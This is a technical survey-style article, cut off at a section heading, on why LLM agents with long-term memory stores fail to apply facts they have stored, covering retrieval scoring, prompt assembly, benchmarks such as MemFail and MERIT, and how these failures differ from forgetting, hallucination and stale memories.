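# When agents with long-term memory fail to use facts they have stored

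## How an agent stores a fact and gets it back

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads a request, chooses actions such as running a command or sending a message, and carries them out through other software. Many agents also have long-term memory in the form of a memory store, a database or set of files outside the model where the agent keeps information from one session to the next. Such an agent can have a correct and important fact in its store, repeat it when a user asks for it, and still carry out a task as if it didn't have it. There are several steps between the conversation in which a user mentions a fact and the action that depends on it, and the fact can be lost at any of them.

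An agent needs a memory store because the LLM it runs on retains nothing between calls. Anything the LLM needs to know about last week must be in this week's prompt (the whole text of its input), which has a maximum length, called the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most agents also work in separate sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an agent takes a task, works through it, and then resets, discarding its observations and tool results. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks must store them somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

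Context windows now reach one or two million tokens, so a developer could try pasting the entire history into every prompt. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives several reasons not to. Models attend well to the beginning and end of a long prompt but lose information in the middle. Rereading the whole history on every turn takes time and money. The history can also contain unresolved contradictions. If the user lived in Berlin and has since moved to Lisbon, the system still has to determine which city is current. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions and then asks about dinner. By then, thousands of tokens of code separate the one relevant sentence from the question.

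The rest of this section uses an invented example. A software team uses an agent to release new versions of its product, and the agent must supply a deployment key, a password-like string, to publish anything on the company's servers. On Monday, during a conversation about slow tests, a developer tells the agent that the deployment key changed to B. On Thursday, in a new session, a colleague writes "Push the new release to production." Using the new key for this release takes five steps: writing the fact down, storing it, searching for it, assembling the prompt, and acting.

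### Writing and storing

Memory systems differ first in what they store. The simplest method splits the conversation into chunks and saves them unchanged, which requires no LLM call. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used chunks of three turns, with speaker names and timestamps. With chunks of that size, the developer's remark about the key would be stored in the same record as two turns about slow tests.

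A second method uses an LLM to extract facts. The same study prompts the LLM for short statements that make sense without the original conversation, so Monday's session would yield a record such as "The deployment key changed to B." Alternatively, the LLM can summarize each session in one paragraph. It might write that on Monday the team discussed slow tests and updated its credentials. That summary omits the letter B, so even a good search of it later could not recover that detail.

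Mem0, built by Chhikara and colleagues, extracts facts and then reconciles them with older ones. For each new fact, it fetches the ten most similar records and has an LLM choose one of four operations: ADD a new record, UPDATE an old one with complementary information, DELETE a record that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing (NOOP). This step should remove "The deployment key is A", but only if that record is among the ten fetched, so search quality matters even when the system is storing a fact.

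What the store then holds may be a flat list. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, describe independent pieces of text, each with an embedding, as the simplest and most widely used design. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Other systems add structure:

- A-Mem, from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, turns each memory into a note with keywords, tags, a description and links to related notes, and may rewrite the older notes when a new one arrives.
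- HippoRAG 2, from Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, breaks passages into subject–relation–object triples, joins these and the passages into a graph, and searches by spreading scores outward from the nodes that match the query.
- MemoryOS, from Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, moves conversation through three tiers: recent exchanges, topic segments and a long-term profile.
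- MemGPT (2023), now developed under the name Letta, gives the model a small working memory inside the prompt and larger stores outside it, with commands for moving text between them.

### Searching

On Thursday the system has to pick a few records out of what may be thousands. The component that does so, the retriever, usually computes an embedding of the query and compares it with the embedding of every record by cosine similarity:

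cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the query's embedding and m is the record's. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings position by position and adds the products. The denominator divides by their vector lengths, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Under the top-k rule, the retriever then returns only the k highest-scoring records.

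Real embeddings are long (those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment have 1,536 numbers), but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. The example here uses three invented dimensions, which represent releases, passwords and access, and office routine. "Push the new release to production" has the embedding (4, 1, 0), and the store holds four records.

| Record | Embedding | Cosine with the query | Rank |
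|---|---|---|---|
| "The last production release went out on Tuesday." | (5, 0, 1) | 0.95 | 1 |
| "Write the release notes before each release." | (4, 0, 2) | 0.87 | 2 |
| "The deployment key changed to B." | (2, 4, 0) | 0.65 | 3 |
| "The office kitchen closes early on Friday." | (0, 0, 3) | 0.00 | 4 |

The key record scores (4×2 + 1×4 + 0×0) / (√17 × √20) = 12 / 18.4 = 0.65. With k = 2, the retriever returns a note about Tuesday and a note about release notes, but not the key record, without which the release fails. If someone then asks "What is the deployment key?", with the embedding (1, 4, 0), and the store is unchanged, the key record scores 0.98 and comes first by a wide margin.

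Keyword scoring ranks records by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a score for each query word that occurs in a record. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long records score slightly lower. BM25 is good at matching exact names and identifiers, which embeddings tend not to distinguish well. It doesn't help with Thursday's request, because the key record shares only the words "the" and "to" with the request.

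Hybrid search combines both methods. It can merge the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each record by summing 1/(c + rank) over both lists, where c is a constant. This doesn't help when both lists rank the needed record low, as they do here. Reranking can sometimes help. Yuan and colleagues pool the top 2k records from each list and have an LLM read the pool and choose the best k. With k = 2, the pool would include all four records in the example, and a capable model might well work out that a release needs a key. In a store of ten thousand records, though, the key record would first have to reach the top four of at least one list.

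Yuan and colleagues tested each of the three ways of writing with each of three ways of searching, on 1,540 questions about long conversations. They set k = 5 and used GPT-5-mini to answer the questions. The figures are the percentages of answers that an LLM judge accepted as correct.

| What the store holds | Cosine | BM25 | Hybrid with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
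| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than the form of the record, since the averages run from 57.1 for BM25 to 77.2 for hybrid search. That conclusion depends heavily on the poor results of BM25 alone. The average gain from cosine to hybrid search is under 4 points, while the choice of what to write makes a difference of almost 8 points with either method. The reranker was also a different model, GPT-5.2. For this model and this set of questions, it does seem solid that raw chunks perform well compared with more compute-intensive processing. Yuan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink where the prompt has less room.

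Keyword scoring seems to work better alongside embedding search than in place of it. Sheverev and colleagues added BM25 keyword scoring to embedding search in several systems and found it the largest single improvement on a collection of 252 papers about transformers (the type of neural network behind LLMs). Those papers contain many distinctive model names and settings. On a second collection, of 81 papers about agent memory, it barely changed the score of their simplest system (7.15 against 7.22 on a ten-point scale).

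### The Generative Agents score

Similarity to the query is not the only possible reason to bring a record back. *Generative Agents* (2023), which described a simulated village whose inhabitants an LLM controlled, set the pattern for much later work with a score of three parts:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the system last retrieved the record. It falls to about 0.70 after three days without use and below 0.03 after thirty. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the LLM assigns when it creates the record. The system rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, adds them with a weight of 1 each, and puts the highest-ranking records into the prompt until no more fit.

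In the deployment example, with recency equal, the key record would outrank the one about release notes if its rescaled importance were more than about 0.23 higher. The importance term can therefore lead the agent to retrieve a fact that it would miss on similarity alone. It probably would not do so here, because the LLM is prompted to rate how poignant a memory is, on a scale from brushing one's teeth to a break-up, and a changed key is not poignant. The LLM also rates the record only once, on Monday, before anyone has requested the release that makes it matter.

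Simulations still use close variants of this formula. *GATSim* (2025), a model of urban travel, adds keyword matching and matching by place and time, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the LLM's importance ratings and a weighted retrieval score. Accounts differ on how widely the formula is used elsewhere. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use it, whereas Yuan and colleagues name plain cosine similarity as the default in most deployed systems. A-Mem's published retrieval formulas use only cosine similarity. The newer additions are mostly hybrid search, rerankers and graphs. Some research systems also use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its own records.

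### From search result to action

Prompt assembly selects the instructions, records and recent messages that go into the model's limited input. For example, Kang and colleagues specify what MemoryOS includes. It always includes the latest seven exchanges, the user's fixed profile and the user's inferred traits. It also adds the ten entries closest to the query from a separate list of facts about the user. To retrieve older conversation, it first searches for five topic segments, then for the best-matching exchanges inside them.

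Monday's message about the key would leave the recent exchanges once seven newer ones arrived. If the system had filed the message in a segment about slow tests, and that segment was not among the five it picked on Thursday, the message could not reach the prompt through that route, even if its own text matched well.

In this design the host program, the ordinary software around the model, runs the search and inserts the results before the model sees anything. The alternative, used by MemGPT, is to give the model a search command and let it decide when to search. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added persistent memory to their products, with different defaults. Some memory is inserted automatically, and some is retrieved only through tool calls that the user can see. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fixed rules such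 as top-k, which are predictable and need little computation but are rigid, and case-by-case judgment by the model, which is flexible but needs more computation and depends on how well the model follows its instructions.

A host program that searches with the user's own words gets the ranking in the table above and does not retrieve the deployment key record. A model with a search command can find the record by searching for "deployment key", but it won't run that search if it treats key A as still valid and sees no need to look anything up.

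In the last step, the agent acts. The record "The deployment key changed to B" is now in the prompt, but the model still has to connect it with the command it is about to issue and put B in that command.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Research on agent memory often uses two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo consists of long conversations between two people, spread over as many as 35 sessions, with questions about single facts, combinations of facts and the order of events. Xu and colleagues give an average length of 9,000 tokens per conversation, while Chhikara and colleagues give 26,000. Either length fits easily into a current context window, so a model given the whole conversation can answer without a memory store. LongMemEval has 500 questions, some of which test whether a system detects that a fact has changed or reports that it has no answer.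 Jiang and colleagues put its smaller version at 103,000 tokens and its larger one at more than a million. Across both benchmarks, they consider only the larger version of LongMemEval big enough to require an external store. Both benchmarks test the system with direct questions about past conversations, which is like asking "What is the deployment key?" rather than requesting a release that needs the key.

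## What counts as an availability failure, and how it differs from forgetting and hallucination

Suppose a developer asks the agent in the deployment example for the current key, and it correctly answers "B". An hour later, a colleague asks the agent to push a release, and it tries to publish with key A. This is an availability failure, which occurs when an agent doesn't apply a fact that is in its memory store, is still valid and is needed for the task. A task needs a fact if the agent would do the task wrongly, unsafely or against the user's stated wishes without it. A stored fact that a task needs is called a critical fact.

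In a delivery failure, the critical fact never reaches the model's prompt, while in a use failure it does but the agent doesn't act on it. A user usually can't tell which has happened. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but doesn't consider it when planning a spring outing, and the plan wouldn't show whether the allergy was in the prompt.

### Hard cases for the four conditions

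Whether a fact counts as stored depends on how much of its detail the task needs. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a user who says "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" and a memory system that shortens this to "allergic to peanuts". If the user asks for a snack, the short record is enough, and an agent that suggests peanut butter has committed an availability failure. If the user asks whether to risk a biscuit that may contain traces of peanut, the answer depends on how severe the allergy is. That detail was lost when the memory was written, so a failure here is not an availability failure. Yuan and colleagues instead use "retrieval failure" for both a search that misses the record and a record that lacks the necessary detail, although a better retriever would fix only the former.

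Validity is harder to judge when a record is true but confidential. Suppose an office agent has stored that an employee will be away next week for surgery. If a colleague asks why she is away and the agent declines to say, it has handled the record correctly. If the colleague instead asks for a meeting next week and the agent books her into it, that is an availability failure, because the agent could have avoided those days without giving the reason. A record is therefore valid for a task if it is true now and the agent has permission to act on it for this request, even if it may not repeat it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly says that using a memory properly can mean restricting it to the conditions that support it, or rejecting it when more reliable evidence contradicts it.

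Many stored facts would improve an answer without being essential to it. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) separates memories that hold the answer from those that only clarify and those that are irrelevant. Leaving out a clarifying memory makes the answer worse but isn't an availability failure. If it were, an agent with thousands of records would fail at almost every request. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) defines need more formally, as a lower bound, in bits, on the information from earlier steps that must stay accessible for the agent to complete the task correctly. The bound depends on the task and on what later steps can look up, not on how the agent represents the information.

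That works well for a deployment key and less well for preferences. For an agent booking a flight, "I usually like a window seat" is helpful, while "never book me an aisle seat" is critical. *Know It, Act on It* expresses the same preference at three levels of strength, which seems the right way to study the boundary between helpful and critical. Reasonable judges will still disagree about some cases in the middle.

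The last condition, that the agent doesn't apply the fact, is hard to check when the answer is right. Suppose the agent publishes with key B because it found B in a configuration file. Then the task didn't need the stored record, and there was no availability failure. If the agent guessed B, the task did need the record and the agent didn't apply it, so this is an availability failure even though it did no damage. A test based only on results can't distinguish either case from successful use of memory.

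In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) take unusual care to ensure that their tasks require memory. In their benchmark, MERIT, a simulated user states a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and a later session requires the agent to act on it with software tools. An automated leak check confirms that the needed value appears nowhere in the later session's inputs and that the tools can't supply it. Without memory, the agent scored zero on these tasks in all nine combinations of subject and difficulty. In early trial runs, some agents issued the refund as soon as the user mentioned it, so the later session began with its goal already met. Mishra and Mishra therefore count a success only if the goal changes from unmet to met during the later session.

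An automatic check detects use by looking for the needed values in the agent's tool calls. A human annotator reviewed 100 episodes and agreed with the check on 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value but the check missed it, typically because the agent had reformatted it. The method therefore somewhat overstates how often agents fail to use a fact.

It is harder to tell whether an agent used a memory when the same information can come from several places. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) points out that an action that matches a memory doesn't prove the agent used that memory, because the agent may already have had the information in view. Their method, MemUse, has an LLM judge compare each memory with everything else the agent could see at that step, then follow the agent's later actions. This gives evidence about what happened in one run, but it doesn't establish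 what the agent would have done without the memory.

### Names for the failure

Researchers have no settled name for this failure, and the names in use cover different parts of it:

- **Blind spot.** *Keep It InMind* (2026) applies this to facts that systems can recall on request but that rarely reach the prompt when an indirect request needs them. These are delivery failures.
- **Ignore Rate.** Mishra and Mishra take the episodes in which all the needed values were in the retrieved memory, and report the share in which the agent's tool calls didn't contain them all. This measures use failure only.
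- **Utilization failure.** For Yuan and colleagues, this means that the search returned at least one relevant memory and the answer was still wrong. They also have a category called "Ignored", for answers that stay the same with and without memory. An answer that was right both times would fit that description, so "Ignored" isn't a count of failures.
- **Retrieved-but-wrong.** *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses this for errors that occur after the search has found the relevant memory. It includes cases where the agent relied on a memory that it should have set aside.
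- **Insufficient Context and Context Miss.** Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use the former when essential information is missing from the model's input and the latter when the model overlooks relevant information in its history. These are close to delivery failure and use failure.
- **Known-information forgetting.** *Epistemic Memory Failures in Long-Form Narrative Agents* reports on an agent that wrote 90 chapters of a novel. Its characters kept asking about, or rediscovering, things they had learned in earlier chapters.
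- **Information loss.** *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, puts forgetting a known fact and ignoring it under one label, whether the agent asks the user again, makes a wrong assumption or violates a constraint.
- **Catastrophic forgetting.** *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses this for an agent that fails to keep and consistently apply instructions such as "never modify production". Elsewhere in machine learning, the term refers to a neural network that loses earlier skills while it trains on new data.

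An Ignore Rate is not directly comparable to a rate of information loss, because the Ignore Rate measures only the last step of the process and the loss rate measures the whole process.

### "Available" in psychology

In the psychology of memory, "available" has a different meaning. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, call information available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it. By their definitions, the deployment key is available on Thursday but not accessible. "Availability failure" follows engineering usage instead, in which a service is available only if users can reach it.

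Their experiment is still a good model for testing agents. They played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students, announcing each category before the words that belonged to it (for example, "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half the students then had the category names on their answer sheets, and half had only numbered lines. The names helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where students who had them recalled 19.8 more words, an increase of 126%. Students who had started without the names then received them for a second test. They recalled significantly more words than before on eight of the nine lists, which shows that the extra words had been in memory during the first test.

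Tulving and Pearlstone also considered whether students were just guessing common members of each category. On a 24-word list where the category names helped relatively little, students given the names wrote down about 3.1 more words on average than students without them, and 1.7 of those extra words were correct. Guessing would add only about 0.16 correct words.

A direct question to an agent works much like a category name, because it matches the stored record better than an indirect request does. But a developer can check whether a fact is there by reading the agent's store, while Tulving and Pearlstone could only infer that a word was in a student's memory. The students also only had to recall words, so the experiment has no counterpart to an agent that has the fact in its prompt and doesn't act on it.

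### The chain of probabilities

For tasks that need a fact, the chance that the agent applies it is a product of three terms:

P(applied) = P(stored) × P(delivered given stored) × P(applied given delivered)

Here "stored" means the record contains the detail the task needs, and "delivered" means that detail reached the model's prompt. Suppose an agent stores 95% of the facts its tasks need, 50% of the stored facts reach the prompt, and the agent applies 80% of those. It then applies 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 38% of the facts it needs. Of the other 62 percentage points, 5 are facts it never stored, 47.5 are delivery failures, and 9.5 are use failures. Applying every delivered fact would raise the total only to 47.5%, while delivering every stored fact would raise it to 76%.

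*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports measurements for most of the chain. It tested FLAN-T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 300 queries. With memory limited to K = 5, the needed fact reached the model for 47.3% of queries, so the product of the first two terms is 0.473. For 12.7% of queries, the fact reached the model but the answer was still wrong. The model therefore had the fact in its prompt and answered correctly for 34.6% of queries, which makes the last term 34.6 / 47.3, or about 0.73.

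The model answered 34.6% of questions correctly with the needed fact in the prompt. Its overall score was 36.3% because it also answered five questions correctly without that fact. It scored zero with no memory, so it probably got those five from other facts in the prompt. The paper attributes five in six failures to facts that didn't reach the prompt, but this count includes the five correct answers. Removing them lowers the share to 51.0 of 63.7 points, or about four in five. The conclusion hardly changes, but undelivered facts and wrong answers need separate counts.

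The formula holds only when all three rates come from the same tasks. A delivery rate from one benchmark multiplied by a use rate from another can't be expected to describe any real agent. Facts that reach the prompt tend to be those with an obvious connection to the request, and these may be easier for the model to apply. If a retriever starts to deliver less obvious facts, the use rate could fall. When a task needs several facts, "delivered" has to mean that all of them arrived. If each of two facts arrives 90% of the time, both arrive 81% of the time only if the misses are independent, and facts in the same record would tend to arrive or go missing together.

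### MemFail's four failure modes

MemFail divides a memory system's work into summarizing a conversation, storing the result and retrieving it. It names a failure for each operation and a fourth for the model that reads the retrieved memories.

| Failure in MemFail | What happens | Term in the chain | Availability failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Deathly allergic" becomes "allergic" | P(stored) | No, if the task needs the lost detail |
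| Storage | The store keeps "Dan likes pizza" after Dan says he now hates it | P(stored) | No |
| Retrieval | A needed record is in the store but not in the results | P(delivered given stored) | Yes, a delivery failure |
| Reasoning | The right records arrive and the answer is still wrong | P(applied given delivered) | Yes, usually a use failure |

Garg and colleagues wrote questions that target each weak point of the memory system. To test summaries, they state conditional facts, such as that a character named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and then ask whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that has stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" leads the model to the wrong answer. To test retrieval, they use chains of facts that come from separate conversations. In one chain, morning espresso leads to a call to the speaker's mother, the call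 leads to planning a day trip, and so on to taking scenic photos, but the question mentions only the espresso.

An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, is given the whole store and the search results and checks each needed memory in a fixed order. It checks for any trace of the memory in the store, then for the critical details, then for the record among the results, and finally for a correct answer. On a sample graded by people, it identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time. The judge classifies each lost memory by the earliest step that failed, so a record that lost its key detail counts as a summary failure even if the search would have missed it anyway. Fixing the summaries could therefore expose more retrieval failures. Consistent with this, a system that stores conversations word for word can't make summary errors, but it did worst on the questions that depend on retrieval.

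Across the four memory systems tested, most errors came from summaries and retrieval. Mem0 was the exception, with many storage failures on long passages. Reasoning failures were close to zero on most of the question sets. That seems hard to reconcile with Xu, Li and Xu's finding, from 8,000 recorded attempts at software repairs, that agents left 51–80% of the relevant memories they received unused, depending on the memory system.

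Most of this gap probably comes from what each study counts. MemFail uses questions that can't be answered without the memory, while the software study counted any relevant memory, and in two of its three systems most deliveries repeated content the agent could still see. The share of tasks solved also differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points between agents with and without memory, so few of the unused memories are likely to have been critical facts. The form of the task matters too, because a MemFail question is directly about the stored fact or the start of the chain that leads to it, while an agent repairing software has to notice that a memory applies.

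### Three checks that locate a loss

A developer with access to the agent can find out where a fact dropped out by running three checks:

1. **Ask for the fact directly**, in a new session. Over many facts, the share of correct answers is called direct recall.
2. **Inspect the prompt** that the model received during the failed task. Over many tasks, the share in which the needed fact was there is called target recall.
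3. **Place the fact in the prompt** and run the task again. This is the in-context control, which shows whether the model can use the fact at all.

The combination of results points to the step that failed:

| Direct question | Task's original prompt | Fact placed in the prompt | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Fact missing | Agent applies it | Writing or storing, unless the search also missed |
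| Right answer | Fact missing | Agent applies it | Delivery |
| Right answer | Fact present | Agent applies it | Use, perhaps because of other text around the fact |
| Right answer | Present or missing | Agent still doesn't apply it | The model can't use the fact for this task |

In the deployment example, the agent answers "B" to the direct question, but the key record isn't in Thursday's prompt. When the record is added, the agent publishes successfully. The original attempt fails because the stored record didn't reach the prompt, so a more capable model given the same prompt would fail too. *Keep It InMind* applies the same logic to whole memory systems and rules out storage as the main cause.

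A right answer to the direct question shows that the fact is in the store, provided that the agent couldn't have guessed it or found it elsewhere. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is absent, because the search can also fail on direct questions. The way to be certain is to read the store, as MemFail's judge does.

The prompt has to be the text sent to the model. Xu, Li and Xu capture requests as they are sent, because some host programs insert memories into a request without saving them in the conversation history. They also check whether a length limit cut a record short, since a log may list a record as retrieved when only its opening words reached the model.

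The in-context control should give the model the required fact and little else, because pasting in the whole history tests something different. When Mishra and Mishra gave GPT-4.1-mini complete transcripts of earlier sessions, it succeeded on only 60% of customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, even though every fact was in the prompt. The control also sets a ceiling on accuracy. In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, the model answered 74.7% of queries correctly when given only the required fact, so about a quarter of its answers would have been wrong under any memory system.

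### Forgetting

An agent has forgotten a fact when the fact is no longer in any store the agent can search. Sometimes this is intentional. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) treats forgetting as a useful function that removes outdated or irrelevant content and frees space. In other cases, the system discards something it will need.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, measured this for assistants that run on a user's own device. Such an assistant keeps past conversation in the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to process the text again. The cache grows with every message, so the device must eventually discard parts of it. The team built 100 conversations of thirty rounds each, in which a user makes everyday requests and mentions two important facts in passing, such as a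 drug allergy or an emergency contact. They compressed the cache to 20% of its size before asking for either fact. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts with the full cache, but only 0–1% after compression with any of the five methods tested.

The team also checked which parts of the cache survived and found that none of the compression methods kept any block that held the facts. In the chain, P(stored) had fallen to zero, so the facts could not be delivered.

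The limit left little room for old facts. Each conversation filled about 161 blocks, and the system kept 32. It reserved about 25 of those for the start of the conversation and the latest messages, leaving about 7 for the other blocks that scored highest. The best method ranked the blocks containing the facts between 16th and 59th. Recall rose to 0.43 when the system kept 40% of the cache and to 0.965 when it kept 80%.

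Results on earlier benchmarks were much better because the compression method was given the final question, which a real assistant doesn't have when it decides what to keep. When Zhu and colleagues also gave the methods the question, the two best recalled 83% and 87% of the facts.

As a rough test of an alternative, Zhu and colleagues prompted the same model to extract lasting facts into a separate store, then added those facts to the prompt when the question came. This recovered the allergy in 51% of cases, and in every miss the model hadn't extracted the fact. So in both designs the losses came before any search, and none was an availability failure. The conversations came from templates, and real users would mention such things less tidily.

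*When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (Song, 2026) studies a loss closer to the boundary. An agent has to answer "May Alice delete the encrypted backup?" using three records. Alice is assigned to backup bundle M, bundle M maps to clearance N, and clearance N permits deletion of the encrypted backup. The middle record shares no important words with the question. If the system can keep only some of its records and chooses them by similarity to the question, it tends to drop the middle one, and then nothing connects Alice to the permission.

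Song built synthetic versions of this problem with 20 records each and a budget twice as large as the three needed records. Choosing by similarity kept all three in 0.03 of runs with an encoder based on word overlap, and in 0.23 with one based on meaning. Song then added to each record's score the relevance of the records that directly depend on it:

score = own relevance + λ × total relevance of the records that depend on it

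With λ = 1, the record that mentions deletion makes the system more likely to keep the one about clearance N, and it kept all three records in 90% and 100% of runs on the two problem types. This effect reaches only one step back in the chain, and in all three runs that still failed, the system lost the first record, which is two steps from the deletion rule. With 50 records and the word-overlap encoder, the success rate fell to 73% on one problem type and 33% on the other. The experiment also supplied the links between records, which a real system would have to infer.

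Song distinguishes this loss from a retrieval failure, in which the needed record survives but ranks too low. The distinction depends on whether the system erases the dropped record. If it does, the agent has forgotten the fact. If the record remains in an archive that the agent can search later, the fact is still stored and the loss is a delivery failure. Song's method selects records after the question is known and determines what is visible for that step, so in a system with a full archive it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary search that returns only a few records.

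### Hallucination

An agent hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true, but an availability failure need not involve a false statement. The novel-writing agent's characters asked about things they already knew, but the story's facts stayed correct and its world stayed consistent, so *Epistemic Memory Failures in Long-Form Narrative Agents* treats the problem as distinct from hallucination. Similarly, an agent that recommends a restaurant with no vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian may still describe the restaurant accurately.

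A model that loses a fact doesn't necessarily invent a false one. In the compressed-memory experiment, the model asked the user to supply the fact again in 196 of 198 failures, and it never invented a different drug or contact. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a fortunate property of the model they tested, not something the memory system guarantees.

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it again more easily in a conversation than in the middle of an automated task. A publishing command has a field for the deployment key, and an agent without the key must stop, search again or put something in the field. If it makes up a plausible string, a delivery failure has led to a hallucination. MemFail includes a milder example. A character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, but the memory system's summary had left out the threshold.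 Asked whether he would start one at about 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker. The correct answer was no, and the original fact didn't mention tinkering. A model would be in the same position if the threshold were stored but a poor search missed it.

The two categories overlap when the fact is in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for the rare answers that directly contradict the memories the search returned. Such an answer is also a use failure if the contradicted memory was correct and necessary. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya use the word more broadly in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, where omission is one of four types of memory error, along with commission, distortion and confabulation. A published hallucination rate can therefore include cases where the agent only left out a fact.

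### Acting on a stale memory

A stale memory is a record that was once true and that a later fact has replaced. An agent that acts on one has applied a fact it shouldn't have, whereas in an availability failure it doesn't apply a fact it should. The same wrong action can be both. If the agent publishes with key A, there are three possibilities:

- The store holds only A, because the system never recorded the change. The agent acted on a stale memory, and there was no availability failure.
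- The store holds both A and B, and the agent used A. It acted on a stale memory, and it also failed to apply B.
- The store holds only B, and the agent took A from an old script in the project. This is an availability failure with no stale memory involved.

*Knowing the Store* (2026) illustrates the middle case with a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. An agent that retrieves the plan but not the cancellation may answer as though the hike were still on. The agent is relying on a stale plan because the cancellation, a valid and critical fact, didn't reach the prompt. It had no reason to look for the cancellation, since nothing in the plan suggests one.

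The overlap affects published error rates. In MERIT's hardest tasks, a user states a value and later revises it, and embedding search can return both versions without showing which is newer. Mishra and Mishra found that the retrieved memories included the correct value in 55 of these episodes and that the agent acted on it in 30, for an Ignore Rate of 0.45. The agent probably acted on the old value in at least some of the other 25. A benchmark that counted actions based on outdated values would include those episodes too, so adding its rate to the Ignore Rate would count the same mistakes twice. MERIT measures harm from outdated memories separately, by inserting outdated records and comparing success with and without them.

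## Facts the search ranks too low

In the deployment example, the key record scored 0.65 and was left out of the prompt because two notes about releases ranked higher. It was still a fairly close match, because people who write about releases often mention keys too. Other critical facts look nothing like the requests they apply to. In one test case from *Keep It InMind*, a user says "I have a tree nut allergy." Many sessions later, the user writes "I want to try making macarons this weekend. Any good recipes?" Standard macarons contain almond flour, and almonds are tree nuts, so the answer should warn the user or offer a different recipe.

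The stored message about an allergy and the later request for macarons share only the word "I", which BM25 gives almost no weight. A stored remark about last weekend's bread recipe would rank higher. Embeddings don't help much either, because they place the allergy near hives and antihistamines, and the macaron request near desserts and baking. Almond flour connects the two, but neither message mentions it. The LLM has learned what goes into a macaron from its training text, but it receives only the records that the retriever has selected.

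The team published the replies of one system, xMemory, in full. It recalled the allergy when asked directly, but when asked for macarons, it gave a recipe that starts with 110 grams of almond flour. It also suggested a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession" and added a note about eggs for people who are pregnant or have weak immune systems. So the search probably returned some personal facts, but only ones that resemble a request for dessert. When the prompt included the allergy, the same LLM, GPT-5-mini, opened its reply with a warning and offered nut-free meringue cookies.

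### The retrieval hypothesis

*Keep It InMind* gives the name "retrieval hypothesis" to an assumption behind most memory systems. If a memory m in the store M is necessary to answer a query q, then a relevance score computed from the query can recover it:

m ∈ Retrieve(M; q, θ) for a suitable choice of θ

Here θ stands for everything a developer can adjust in the search, such as the embedding model, the scoring rule or the path through a graph. The hypothesis is reasonable for a question like "What am I allergic to?", which resembles the record that answers it. The macaron request is a counterexample if no practical choice of θ retrieves the allergy record.

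The word "practical" is needed because the hypothesis would be almost trivially true if θ could be a capable LLM that checks every stored record for relevance to the request. That would take one model call per record, which defeats the purpose of a search, so the team limits θ to efficient similarity computations. Some of the same researchers later built a retriever that falls outside this limit, and its results affect how widely the original conclusion applies.

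The team calls a memory and a query an implicit association if they meet three conditions:

1. **Necessity.** A safe, correct or appropriate answer requires the memory.
2. **Semantic distance.** The memory and the query are far apart in their words, their embeddings and their topics.
3. **Knowledge bridge.** Some piece of background knowledge connects them.

All three conditions hold when a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece, because many lilies are toxic to cats. They also hold when a user with a pending application for US permanent residence asks for tips on a short trip to Canada, because leaving the US without advance permission can jeopardize the application. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) describes a wheelchair user who asks an agent to book a hotel and doesn't mention the wheelchair. Relying on memories that match the request, the agent picks a hotel that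 meets every stated wish but that the user can't use.

The deployment key meets the first and third conditions but only partly meets the second, so it is a borderline case. A better retriever or a slightly larger k might be enough to find it.

### How InMind separates the possible causes

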